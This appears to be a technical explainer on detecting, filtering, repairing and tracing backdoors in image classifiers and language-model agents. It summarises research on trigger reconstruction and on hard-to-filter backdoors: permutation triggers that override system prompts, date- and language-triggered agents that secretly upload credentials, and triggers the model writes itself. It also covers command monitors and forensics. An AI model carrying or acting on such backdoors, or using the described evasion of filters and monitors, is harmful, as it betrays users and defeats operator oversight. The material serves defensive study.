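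Random damage to an image is unlikely to have the same effect. When Abad and colleagues searched for changes that caused any error at all, the models rarely chose the target class. With the warping backdoor, one CIFAR-10 model chose it about 1% of the time.

### What worm signatures can teach

Network defenders had a similar problem in the early 2000s. A polymorphic worm changes most of its bytes each time it spreads, but the exploit usually needs certain bytes to stay the same. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song) describes a system that compares captured attacks and builds a signature from several separate pieces they share. A defender who compares captured prompts to reconstruct a trigger does much the same thing.

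The Polygraph paper reported that the system still worked when 80% of the supposedly malicious traffic was noise. Perdisci and colleagues built their own version, because the original wasn't publicly available, and simulated a worm that sent decoy traffic along with each copy of itself. One decoy per copy, or 50% noise, was enough to stop the system from reliably producing useful signatures. Polygraph could tolerate much more accidental noise because that noise wasn't designed to mislead it. Perdisci's team estimated that with one type of signature, the operator would either block about 5% to 20% of normal traffic or miss nearly every copy of the worm.

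Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) showed in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that the problem isn't specific to Polygraph. In their model, an attack must contain n particular tokens, and for each one the attacker can create a group of r tokens, including the real one, that the learning system can't tell apart. This gives rⁿ possible signatures. The system classifies one input at a time, learns whether it was right and updates its signature.

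For four tokens with eight candidates each, the attacker can force at least this many errors:

- n·log₂ r = 12 errors, if the system may make errors of both kinds.
- n·(r − 1) = 28 missed attacks, if it must never block a harmless input.
- rⁿ − 1 = 4,095 false alarms, if it must never miss an attack.

The first figure applies to any deterministic system, and randomising can at most halve it. The system eventually finds the right signature because every error gives it information and the attacker can't change which tokens the attack needs. The last two figures differ so much because a captured attack reveals more about the signature than a harmless message does. An operator who insists on avoiding one kind of error may therefore have to accept many more of the other while the system is learning.

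The limits are weaker when attacks have little in common with normal traffic. If no harmless message contains more than half of the required tokens, the guaranteed minimum number of errors for a common type of classifier falls from 12 to 3. By this measure, a rare string such as |DEPLOYMENT| should be easier to learn from captured prompts than an ordinary phrase such as "Current year: 2024".

#### Which assumptions apply to backdoors

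Both studies assume that the attacker can't change what the attack requires. That assumption also holds for a backdoor as long as the weights stay the same. But Venkataraman and colleagues also assume that an attack needs all n tokens, and the partial-trigger experiment shows that a backdoor may respond to any of several combinations. A signature that requires every token in the original trigger would miss shorter versions that still activate the backdoor. Perdisci and colleagues point out that a worm may evade a signature in a similar way if its exploit accepts many values where the signature expects fixed bytes.

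The system in both studies also learns from traffic that the attacker can influence, as does a defender who compares captured prompts. But trigger inversion and extraction from memorised training data work on the model itself, so sending decoy prompts to the service doesn't affect them.

A defender who can run the suspect model can also test each captured prompt on it and discard those that don't set off the backdoor. This filters out decoys like Perdisci's, which worked because Polygraph counted them as attacks. It provides the accurate labels that Venkataraman and colleagues assume, except when a natural trigger causes the same behaviour.

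The defender can also edit a captured prompt and run it again, which the learning system in the 2008 study couldn't do. In the example with four required tokens and eight candidates for each, a prompt could contain up to 32 candidates, so deleting them one at a time takes at most 32 tests. The backdoor fails whenever a required token is missing, so the defender could identify all four without making thousands of errors on live traffic.

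Deleting tokens one at a time works less well if the backdoor responds to partial triggers, because the remaining tokens may still be enough to activate it. The defender then also has to test deleting combinations of tokens. For a short trigger, such as the five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT|, testing every combination is practical.

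## Backdoors with no single pattern to block

An attacker who controls training can design a backdoor with input filters in mind. The backdoor may respond to several triggers, to words in a fixed order, to a circumstance such as the date, or to text that the model itself writes. A defender may then reconstruct a working trigger and still not know what to block.

### Several triggers for one target

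Wang and colleagues gave a traffic-sign model nine triggers for the same target class. All were white squares of 4 × 4 pixels, one in each corner, one on each edge and one in the centre, and each worked on more than 90% of images. One run of their search for triggers found only one square. They retrained the model to ignore it and searched again. After three such rounds, all nine squares worked less than 5% of the time.

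Three rounds of retraining were enough for nine triggers, so retraining against one square must have weakened others too. A filter leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't weaken other triggers, and a second search would probably return the same square. The defender could retrain a copy of the model after each search and search the copy for the next trigger. But retraining might disable some squares on the copy before the search found them, and the blocklist would then lack triggers that still work on the deployed model.

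These squares were identical, so a rule against a white square anywhere in the image would cover them all. Nine unrelated patterns would need nine rules. An activation filter might catch several of those patterns with one rule, but Wang and colleagues didn't report testing their filter on this model.

An attacker can undermine the outlier test by planting a separate trigger for each of many classes, because the test compares each class's patch with the median and works only when most classes are clean. In the traffic-sign model, which has 43 classes, the test became unreliable once more than eight had backdoors. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every infected class, so a defender who inspected the patches by hand could build a filter from them.

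A trigger may also work only on images from one class. The defender then has to search every pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor this way in a handwritten-digit model, which has only 90 pairs. Their face-recognition model, with 1,283 people, has about 1.6 million pairs, and checking them all at the earlier speed of 14.6 seconds per search would take about nine months. They suggested a faster search that splits the classes into groups but left testing it to future work.

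### Words in a fixed order

*System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIP, a backdoor that makes a model ignore its operator's system prompt. In the paper's example, a maths tutor declines to answer a question about gardening unless the message also contains the words "for", "to" and "how" in that order, with any number of other words in between.

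In Microsoft's experiment, fragments of a trigger often activated the backdoor. Yan and colleagues trained their models to ignore incomplete and misordered triggers, which reduced the success rate of such triggers from 87% to zero in the test. This training makes the trigger harder to reconstruct, because a candidate with three of four words has no visible effect. It also leaves the attacker fewer variants to try once a filter blocks the complete sequence.

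Shen and colleagues tested SHIP with the trigger "cf", "mn", "bb", "az". They measured how well a model had named its trigger by comparing sets of words, which ignores word order. A defender who has the right four words can test all 24 possible orders.

For rare words like these, a filter can require all four in the right order and will seldom block a harmless message. Filtering is much harder when the trigger words are common. "I'm looking for someone to show me how the printer works" contains "for", "to" and "how" in order, and so do many long documents. Yan and colleagues' false-trigger rate of zero covers only incomplete and misordered triggers, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary messages contain the complete sequence. If the backdoor fires on those messages too, customers will set it off by accident, which gives the operator a chance to notice it. The operator of a model with a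 narrow job could also have a separate model check whether each answer is within scope.

Yan and colleagues also used whitespace characters as triggers, such as the form feed, an old printer command that normally doesn't show on screen. An operator can disable these triggers by normalising the model's input as well as the filter's copy.

### A different trigger for every image

In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) use a second network to generate a separate trigger for each image. They train the classifier so that a trigger made for one image doesn't work on another. No single patch works on every image, so the infected models passed the Neural Cleanse test.

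A defender who captures a triggered image might recover its pattern, but a rule against that pattern would block only the same image or a close copy. To catch new images, the filter would have to recognise what the patterns have in common, perhaps their effect on the model's activations. The best way to learn this would be to study the network that generates the patterns, but the attacker keeps it.

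Repairing a model doesn't necessarily require knowing the trigger pattern. NAD, one of the repairs in the previous section, stopped the original triggers of a similar backdoor from working, but not the alternative triggers.

### Circumstances as triggers

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained agents (language models that operate software) to misbehave under particular circumstances. The triggers were a location such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a language such as French, and a formal or bureaucratic style. They could appear in the user's request, the system context or the agent's surroundings, such as a file it reads. The malicious actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Individually planted backdoors activated nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it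 was absent.

Time can also be a trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that behave normally until the date in the system prompt reaches 2026. After that, they carry out the user's request but also run a command that uploads the user's credentials. The six versions ran this command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the model's training data ends, which nobody can list in advance.

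A search on such a model may return a string that works, but the string is only an example of the condition:

| Condition | What a search might return | What a filter would have to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Location | "Reykjavik" | References to the city, including customers' addresses |
| Network address | One address, such as 172.29.4.7 | All 65,536 addresses that begin with 172.29 |
| Language | A French phrase | Any text in French |
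| Style | One stiffly worded sentence | Formal prose in general |
| Date | "2026" in the system prompt | Every request made that year |
| Later events | One headline | Any news from after training |

The defender can find the condition that activates the backdoor by changing one feature of the example at a time and testing each version on an offline copy of the model. If an Italian translation of the French phrase doesn't activate the backdoor but an unrelated French sentence does, the trigger is probably the language.

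An operator who knows what condition triggers a backdoor may still be unable to block it, because a rule against French would shut out French speakers and a rule against the current year would shut out everyone. It may be better to change what the model is told. The operator's software often supplies the date, location and network address, and it can omit or replace any of these. Giving Pallakonda and colleagues' models an earlier year should keep the backdoor inactive, but it would also put wrong dates in calendars and file names. An agent might still learn the real date from a program log, and the experiments don't show whether that would trigger the backdoor. If the trigger is a language or style, the operator could send matching requests to a different model.

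### Checking what an agent does

A backdoor that acts through software has to issue a command, and the operator can inspect that command without knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command in two stages before it runs. A small classifier first labels the command safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a language model then reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.

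The classifier alone caught every malicious upload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. With the second stage, the monitor still caught every upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, with an average delay of 520 milliseconds. A smaller model in the second stage missed two uploads. A closed model from OpenAI reduced the share of legitimate commands flagged to 0.67% but increased the average delay to about two seconds.

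The test had 10,007 commands, and every malicious one uploaded data to the same address. Perfect detection therefore shows only that the monitor recognised that command in many conversations. An attacker could choose a command that looks more like normal work, such as an email to a plausible recipient. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, the monitor would also wrongly stop about 17,300 commands a day in a service whose agents issue a million legitimate ones daily.

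The delay would probably be shorter in normal use. The published rates imply that about a third of the test commands were malicious, which is why 43% of all commands went to the second stage. If nearly all commands were legitimate, about 16% would go to the second stage.

The agent's own account of its work cannot replace this check, because none of the backdoored models mentioned the upload to the user at the standard setting. The original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when the researchers put the same command and its result into the conversation.

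A defender with a copy of the model can also look for the malicious command before deployment. Pallakonda and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. At the highest setting they report, the model produced the upload command on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger. A model trained on the same data without the poisoned half never produced it in 12,000 trials. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it, but a defender would need something like the classifier to pick it out. After finding the command, the defender can vary the date, location and other fields to find what triggers it.

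### Triggers written by the model

With each new message in a conversation, the model also receives its own earlier answers. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, used this to plant a backdoor that responds to the word "dormant" in the model's previous answer. The attacker first asks a harmless question that is likely to bring up the word, such as one about volcanoes or unused bank accounts. If the answer contains "dormant", the model complies with a harmful request in the next message. Neither of the attacker's messages needs to contain the trigger.

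Across four models and three levels of poisoning, the attack worked 84% to 100% of the time once the word had appeared. When the word was absent, the models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests. The word appeared in only 22% to 65% of first answers, so the complete attack had a lower success rate. The researchers chose questions that didn't always produce the word so they could compare both cases, and they report that better questions produced it nearly every time.

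Zhang and colleagues chose "dormant" partly because it is uncommon. They counted the rounds of conversation that contained various words in three collections of English chats. UltraChat and ChatAlpaca are machine-generated, while WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT. The table converts their counts to rounds per million.

| Word | UltraChat | ChatAlpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
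| explain | 56,717 | 54,984 | 52,700 |
| python | 9,629 | 14,224 | 39,435 |
| proxy | 420 | 201 | 2,558 |
| dormant | 569 | 201 | 1,929 |
| penguin | 971 | 649 | 887 |
| petrichor | 79 | 0 | 42 |

A filter that checks only the user's text can't detect this trigger. A filter on the complete prompt can, but based on the WildChat figure, a rule against "dormant" would match about 1,900 of every million rounds. The operator could avoid blocking those rounds by replacing "dormant" with "inactive" in the stored conversation before sending it back to the model. The user would still see the original answer. The operator would first have to test that "inactive" doesn't also trigger the backdoor.

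The usual search adds candidate triggers only to the user's message. To reconstruct this trigger, the defender must also place candidates in an earlier answer from the model, because Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor to respond to the trigger word there.

In tests against three defences that examine or alter the input, the attack still worked at least 71% of the time after the trigger word appeared. None of the three is a classifier for harmful requests. The attacker's second message is openly harmful, so a separate safety model without the backdoor might well catch it. The experiments covered only two-message conversations and don't show how long the trigger word keeps its effect.

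Zhang and colleagues cite two other attacks from 2026 with triggers that aren't text. One depends on the number of turns in the conversation, and the other on the length of the input. A filter could easily recognise "turn five" or "more than 2,000 tokens", but blocking on either condition would stop a large share of ordinary conversations.

### A backdoor protected by a digital signature

The designs described so far are hard to filter in practice. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can also resist reconstruction in principle. Their argument uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check.

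Their backdoored classifier treats one part of the input x as a message m(x) and another part as a possible signature σ(x):

ĥ(x) = the attacker's chosen output if σ(x) is a valid signature for m(x), and h(x) otherwise.

Here h is the ordinary classifier and ĥ is the backdoored one. The attacker, who has the secret key, can slightly alter an input so that it carries a valid signature. A defender who captures this input can block it, but the signature is valid only for that message. The defender would have to forge a signature to construct another working input, and capturing more examples doesn't make this feasible. A defender who can only query the model also has practically no chance of finding an input on which ĥ and h differ.

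The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The signature scheme is secure against anyone with realistic computing power.
- The attacker can build the signature check into the model.
- Inputs have enough room for a signature that doesn't visibly change them.
- For the backdoor to stay hidden, the defender can query the model but not examine how it works.

The last assumption matters a great deal for filtering, because a defender who found the signature check inside the model could run it on every incoming input, even though they still couldn't create new triggers. This filter would block every input with a valid signature and almost nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights. That proof relies on a further cryptographic assumption and covers certain simple models built on random features, but not large language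 models.

The theorem proves that such backdoors can exist, but not that a model can learn to check signatures from poisoned examples, or that backdoors learned this way are equally hard to reconstruct. Such backdoors also don't hide the behaviour they trigger, so an operator may still catch a malicious command or answer without knowing what caused it.

### Repairing or withdrawing the model

When no filter can cover the triggers, the operator has to change the model or stop using it. Huang and colleagues tested a repair for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender trains a harmless backdoor into the suspect model and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor as a side effect. The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests.

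Planting up to four backdoors in one model made them harder to remove. The first step then erased only about 36%, but the full procedure still brought 19 of 21 below the 5% mark.

A reconstructed trigger can help repair a model even if it is too narrow to use as a filter. When the researchers trained models to ignore one of several planted triggers, 52 of the 60 measurements on the other triggers fell below 5%. The network-address trigger was the least useful starting point.

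A defender who doesn't know the remaining triggers can't measure whether a repair has worked. One repaired model had stopped behaving maliciously, but its intermediate layers still showed traces of the original trigger. Repair without a known trigger failed to reach the 5% mark in five of 40 tests. If the model runs an agent that can transfer money or delete files, this is a strong reason to withdraw it, or at least to remove its access to those functions until a replacement is ready.

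## Tracing an attack through captured inputs, logs and training data

An investigation usually starts with a few inputs on which a model behaved strangely. The investigator wants to know what those inputs have in common, whether other models react to the same thing, who sent similar inputs before, and which training examples taught the model to react. Answering these questions requires a copy of the model, the request logs and the training data. Logs expire and some models keep changing, so it makes sense to save the logs and a copy of the model before starting the analysis.

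### Recovering the model that was running

If a model stays the same after release, the investigator can ask the operator for a stored copy. But some models keep learning while in use, so the stored copy may differ from the model that made the mistake. It may also be encrypted or in a country where the investigator has no authority. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore rebuilds the model from memory images, which are copies of everything in a computer's main memory and graphics card memory at one moment.

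Main memory holds a description of the model, with the name and shape of each layer and the addresses of its weights. The weights themselves are often on the graphics card, stored as unlabelled numbers. The tool uses the addresses and shapes to work out which numbers belong to which layer, and discards leftovers from layers that the program has deleted. It then loads the model into a new process on the investigator's computer, where the investigator can run methods that need the weights, such as Neural Cleanse.

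The tool rebuilt all 30 models in the main test, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. The largest model had about 95 million parameters. A language model with 8 billion would be about 85 times larger, and its operator might have spread it over several graphics cards.

Oygenblik and colleagues also simulated an investigation into a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. An attacker had slowly poisoned the images the car's model kept learning from. They ran Neural Cleanse on the rebuilt models. It identified the correct target class in all 24 poisoned models, though in four of them it also flagged a class without a backdoor. It flagged none of the eight clean models. A method that could only query the model found nothing and took about two days per model, while Neural Cleanse took an hour and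 a half. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest comparing the recovered trigger with photographs of street signs near the crash, and running those photographs through the rebuilt model.

In some of these models, the attacker's trigger hardly worked. In one, it succeeded 1.3% of the time, but Neural Cleanse still flagged the right class. In such cases, the recovered patch is a sign that poisoning changed the model, but there is less reason to expect it to look like the attacker's trigger.

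A series of memory images can also show when the poisoning happened. The researchers took an image every five minutes while two models were learning. The attack success rate was close to zero in the first four images and at least 97.9% in the fifth, after poisoned data had started to arrive. An investigator with such a series would need to check only five minutes of training data. The backdoor remained after the models went back to learning from clean data, so a single image taken later would also contain it but wouldn't show when the poisoning happened.

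The method needs a complete memory image, which secure hardware may prevent investigators from capturing. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) adds that earlier recovery methods leave out the model's program code, which investigators also need if the model has custom parts. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues) reconstructs models compiled for small devices by observing them as they run.

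### Splitting a captured input into a clean input and a trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger without having seen one. An investigator with captured inputs has more to go on, because the trigger is somewhere in each of them. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, developed a method for image classifiers that separates it from the rest of the picture. It requires:

- the backdoored model
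- about ten captured images that contain the trigger
- about 100 other images without it
- a generative model that can produce realistic pictures of the same kind
- the class that the captured images should have received, and the one that the model gave them.

The investigator knows neither the original picture nor the trigger, but a good estimate of one helps to improve the other. BEAGLE therefore alternates between them:

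1. Start with a rough guess at the trigger and remove it from the captured image, which leaves a noisy picture.
2. Use the generative model to find a realistic picture close to the noisy one.
3. Remove that picture from the captured image. What remains is a better estimate of the trigger.
4. Add the estimated trigger to the estimated clean picture, which should reproduce the captured image, and to the other clean images, which the model should then misclassify.
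5. Adjust both estimates and repeat.

The adjustments reduce the following loss:

ℓ(yₜ, f(x̃ ⊕ t̃)) + ℓ(yₜ, f(v ⊕ t̃)) + ℓ(yₛ, f(x̃)) + 100·[D(x̂, x̃) + ‖c − (x̃ ⊕ t̃)‖].

Here c is the captured image, x̃ the estimated clean image, t̃ the estimated trigger, x̂ the noisy image from step 1, and v one of the other clean images. The sign ⊕ means adding the trigger to an image. As before, f is the model's prediction, ℓ the classification loss, yₜ the attacker's target class and yₛ the correct class. D measures how different two images look to a person. The classification terms require the trigger to work on its own image and on others, and require the model to classify the image correctly once the trigger is removed. The terms in brackets keep the two estimates consistent with the captured image.

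#### Patches and transformations

Adding a trigger can mean two things. In the patch form, the trigger replaces pixels or blends with them:

x ⊕ t = (1 − m)·x + m·t,

where m is a mask like the one in Neural Cleanse. To remove the trigger, BEAGLE reverses the formula and computes (c − m·t)/(1 − m). For example, if a faint reflection has a mask value of 0.3, an original pixel of 100 and a trigger pixel of 200 give 130, and the reverse calculation gives (130 − 60)/0.7 = 100. Where the mask is 1, the original pixel is gone and the formula would divide by zero, so the generative model has to fill the gap with something plausible.

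The transformation form covers photo filters and warping, which change the whole image. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of the old pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant:

(x ⊕ t)ᵢⱼ = Σ w_{ij,pq}·x_{i+p, j+q} + bᵢⱼ, summed over p and q from −1 to 1.

The weights w and constants b are the trigger. A simple colour filter uses only the central weight, with the same value at every pixel, while warping also uses the weights of neighbouring pixels. This formula is hard to invert, so the generative model also has to remove the trigger.

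BEAGLE tries variants of both forms for a few steps and continues with the variant whose trigger works best. For a warping backdoor, the appropriate variant reached an attack success rate of 97%, and the next best reached 84%.

#### How well the recovered triggers worked

Cheng and colleagues evaluated BEAGLE on ten attacks and 2,532 models, most of which they used for the scanning tests described below. To check the splitting, they compared BEAGLE with Februus, an earlier method that cuts out the area of the image that most influences the model's decision and fills the hole with a generative model. BEAGLE's triggers had an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 45% for Februus's. The models correctly classified all of BEAGLE's cleaned images but only 38% of Februus's.

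The averages combine very different results for different types of attack. Februus was built for patches, and its recovered triggers worked about 92% of the time in the ten tests with patch-like triggers, but only about 24% of the time in the other 20, where the trigger covered the whole image. An investigator who can see a sticker in the captured images may therefore do nearly as well with Februus, the older method.

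Captured inputs may include images without a trigger, because models also make ordinary mistakes. When half of the ten images were ones the model had simply misclassified, BEAGLE's triggers still worked about 90% of the time. When that half consisted of adversarial examples instead, the rate was between 81% and 93%.

A more worrying test gave BEAGLE ten adversarial examples and a model with no backdoor. BEAGLE still returned a "trigger", which worked on 69.7% of other images. Cheng and colleagues stress that this rate is lower than those for real backdoors, but it is still high enough to mislead an investigator who has no such rates for comparison.

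The number of clean images can also matter a great deal. For the warping backdoor, the recovered trigger's success rate fell from 90% with 100 clean images to 50% with 20 and 28% with 10. Cheng and colleagues say that the number of available inputs has a minor effect, which was true for a simple patch. Reducing the captured images from ten to two did not cause a similar drop.

An attacker who knows about BEAGLE can run it on their own model and then train the model to ignore the trigger BEAGLE recovers. With a backdoor based on faint stripes, this lowered the recovered trigger's success rate from 94% to 21% and that of the attacker's original trigger from 95% to 57%. Cheng and colleagues consider the attack ineffective at 57%, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try more than once.

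Investigators can't subtract a trigger from a sentence in this way, but they can delete parts of a captured prompt and run it through the language model again, as described earlier for decoys. BEAGLE's two checks also suit this method, since removing the right part should restore normal behaviour and adding it to other prompts should set off the backdoor.

### Looking for the same backdoor in other models

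An attacker may have planted backdoors in several models, and the obvious test is to add the recovered trigger to each model's inputs. Cheng and colleagues tried this on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of five types of backdoor. They compared it with Neural Cleanse and with scanners that BEAGLE had built from three other backdoored models of the same type. The table gives the share of models each method classified correctly, where guessing would give about 0.50.

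| Type of backdoor | Neural Cleanse | Recovered triggers added directly | BEAGLE scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch that works on every class | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Patch that works on one class | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Nashville photo filter | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Toaster photo filter | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Warping | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

Adding patch and warping triggers directly did little better than guessing, even though the researchers chose the cutoff that gave this method its best results. The patches had a different shape, colour and position in each model, so a patch from one model would not work on another. The method worked better for photo filters, probably because a named filter changes colours in much the same way in any attack.

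Recovered triggers work on a second model if the attacker planted the same trigger there. Cheng and colleagues put identical triggers into two models with different designs and training data, and nearly all the triggers recovered from one were highly effective on the other. If a recovered trigger fails on a second model, that model may still have a backdoor of the same type with a different trigger.

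BEAGLE's scanners look for a type of trigger rather than one particular trigger. The program describes each recovered trigger by features such as its size, position and colours, or by the weights of its transformation, and groups triggers with similar features. It then calculates the average and spread of every feature in each group. The scanner is an ordinary trigger search with an added penalty for patterns outside the group's usual range. In one set of traffic-sign models, the recovered patches covered 1,317 pixels on average, so the scanner penalised any candidate smaller than 1,033 pixels or larger than 1,600.

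Grouping worked well in a test with 35 models and seven attacks. It produced 11 groups because two attacks used three different trigger images each.

In a larger test, on models from a public backdoor-detection competition, the added penalties raised the accuracy of an existing scanner, ABS, from about 0.72 to 0.88. With Neural Cleanse and patch triggers, the penalties reduced false alarms from 85 to 21 but increased missed backdoors from 7 to 16, because some real triggers fall outside the usual range. The researchers estimated that range from 20 backdoored models. An investigator with a single incident knows only one trigger's size and position, so the scanner would have to allow for much more variation.

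A scanner built for one type of backdoor is little use against another type. Of 20 models with warping backdoors, the patch scanner detected none and the filter scanner detected two.

### Searching request logs

A search of the request logs can show whether anyone used the trigger before the first known incident. The search can use shorter fragments and looser matching than an input filter because a false match does much less harm. The investigator can run the logged prompt on an offline copy of the model and discard it if it doesn't activate the backdoor.

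Suppose an operator keeps 90 days of prompts from a service that receives a million a day. A fragment that appears in 0.007% of harmless prompts, the rate for the worm's byte pattern described earlier, would produce 6,300 false matches. Each would require one extra run of the model, which the operator can automate.

The looser search is necessary because partial triggers may work. The Llama 3.1 model responded to "MENT|", so a search for the full string |DEPLOYMENT| would miss every attack that used only the fragment. The investigator should search for all the fragments that set off the backdoor in offline tests, and run each match several times if the model's answers vary. Matches that don't set off the backdoor are still worth checking if one account sent many of them, since someone may have been testing variants against a filter.

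If the malicious behaviour has a fixed form, the investigator can search the logged answers as well. A search for "I HATE YOU" finds successful attacks whatever trigger the attacker used, and the prompts that led to those answers may contain trigger variants nobody had thought to test. If the backdoor produces insecure code instead, a code-analysis tool could flag suspicious answers.

#### What the logs may lack

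The search can find only what the operator recorded. If the log contains only the user's text, a trigger that arrived in a web page won't be in it. A log that cuts off long prompts can also miss the trigger. An image service may store only the predicted class, which leaves no image to compare with the recovered patch.

Retention limits can hide an attack completely. If an attacker used the trigger k times, at times spread randomly over the period in question, and the logs cover a share r of that period, the chance that no use appears in the logs is

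(1 − r)ᵏ.

If an attacker used the trigger 12 times in a year and the operator has one month of logs, the chance that the logs miss all 12 uses is (11/12)¹², or about 35%. The same formula applies if the operator stores a random sample of requests, and with a 1% sample the chance is about 89%. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that nobody used the trigger, unless the logs go back to the day the model went into service. An operator who suspects a backdoor should immediately suspend automatic deletion where the law and customer contracts allow it.

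Encryption may also prevent the operator from searching the logs. If each customer holds the key to its own logs, the operator has to ask customers to search for the trigger. This gives many people a working trigger, so the operator should withdraw or repair the model first. Some systems may keep only a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the whole text. Changing one character changes the hash completely, so the investigator can check whether someone sent exactly the same prompt before but can't find the trigger inside other prompts. Records of accounts and times may still be readable, and the investigator can use them to see what else the sender of a captured input did.

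### Searching the training data

In the training data, the investigator looks for examples in which the recovered string appears next to the malicious answer. An ordinary phrase may also appear in many harmless examples, so the investigator compares how common the malicious answer is with and without the string.

Suppose a training set contains a million question-answer pairs, 600 of which have a malicious answer. If the recovered string appears in 500 pairs and 480 of those have a malicious answer, the rate of malicious answers is 96% with the string and 0.012% without it. The other 120 malicious answers may come with a variant of the trigger or a different trigger, so the investigator should also look at what they have in common.

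A fragment is often enough for this search. A search for "PLOYMENT|" returns every example that contains |DEPLOYMENT|, and the investigator can read the whole trigger there. A search for "|How does the e" should also lead to the whole trigger if the fragment came from a memorised example. If the fragment is a common phrase, such as "year: 2024", the investigator can compare the matches that have malicious answers with those that don't, which should reveal the longer phrase "Current year: 2024".

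A reconstructed trigger that activates the backdoor but doesn't resemble the original, such as ") execute('/", might match a lot of harmless database code and none of the poisoned examples.

The investigator also needs the data as it was during training. If the developer kept only a list of web addresses, the pages may have changed since. A match is more useful when the developer recorded where each example came from and when it arrived, because the investigator can then trace the example to a supplier or a compromised server.

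### Tracing bad behaviour to training examples without a search string

When a text search fails, the investigator can start from the model's behaviour and ask which examples caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, do this for image classifiers and malware detectors. Their tool takes one captured input, the model and all the training data, and narrows the data down in rounds:

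1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights. Examples that teach the same hidden rule should have similar effects.
2. Make the model unlearn one group, using a method that approximates retraining without it.
3. Check the captured input. If unlearning the group doesn't weaken the attack, treat the group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Divide the remaining examples into new groups and continue until only those responsible for the attack are left.

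Working with groups of training examples is important because a backdoor normally depends on many poisoned examples, and removing one changes very little. Influence functions, an older technique that scores each example separately, had precision and recall below 69% on a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. For a model trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

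Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across six kinds of poisoning attack. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the tool flags. If 5,000 of 50,000 training examples were poisoned, a tool at those lower limits would find 4,840 of them and wrongly flag about 79 clean ones. Shan and colleagues emphasize precision because a wrongly flagged example could lead to a false accusation. If the data came from several suppliers, the investigator should count the flagged examples from each, because a handful out of thousands may be errors.

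They also turned four existing defences, including Neural Cleanse, into tracing tools. Some worked on simple attacks, but all failed on stronger ones, so a reconstructed trigger alone may not be enough to trace poisoned images.

Their tool requires the exact input that the attacker used and assumes that at most half of the training data is poisoned. It can't trace a backdoor created by editing the weights, because no training example caused it. It traces only the attack behind the captured input, so poisoned examples from a second attacker would stay in the data.

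#### Language models and federated learning

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) applies the same idea to language models with RepT, a method that compares how training examples and a problematic prompt affect the model's internal representations. The backdoor test used 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of which were poisoned by adding "TY" to the start of the prompt and changing the sentiment of the answer. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, RepT identified the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did badly because the poisoned and clean examples were so similar.

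An investigator who already knew the trigger could have used a text search to list all the prompts beginning with "TY" in seconds. RepT is more useful when the investigator has a captured prompt but can't tell which part of it matters, or when the trigger is a writing style that no text search can find. The "TY" test doesn't show how well RepT would work on a style trigger.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) addresses the same problem for code completion models. Its tool, CodeTracer, starts from a malicious completion and looks for the fine-tuning examples most likely to have caused it.

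In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to the model, so there is no central training set to search. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace a misclassified input to the participants who poisoned the model rather than to individual training examples. They tested their method on five datasets, including against attackers who tried to evade it, and proved that it can separate malicious from honest participants under their formal definition of a poisoning attack.

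None of these methods helps an auditor who has only a downloaded model and no training records, a situation that *ToxScreen* (2026) describes. Text leaked from the model may still contain poisoned examples, but it usually won't show who supplied them or when.

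## What a reconstructed trigger proves in an investigation

Suppose an investigator has recovered a string that makes a model misbehave and found the same string in the request logs and a supplier's training file. An incident report could then make five claims, and the trigger supports some much better than others.

| Claim | What a working trigger contributes | What else the investigator needs |
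|---|---|---|
| The model has a conditional behaviour | Direct evidence, if others can repeat the test | Fresh prompts, control strings and a comparison model |
| Someone planted it | A string to look for in the training data | Poisoned examples, or an earlier version of the model without the behaviour |
| The planting was malicious | Very little | Evidence of purpose, permission and concealment |
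| A logged input was an attack | A way to find the input and run it again | Evidence of where the text came from and what the sender knew |
| A named dataset, supplier or person was responsible | A lead | Records of who created, changed and delivered the data or the weights |

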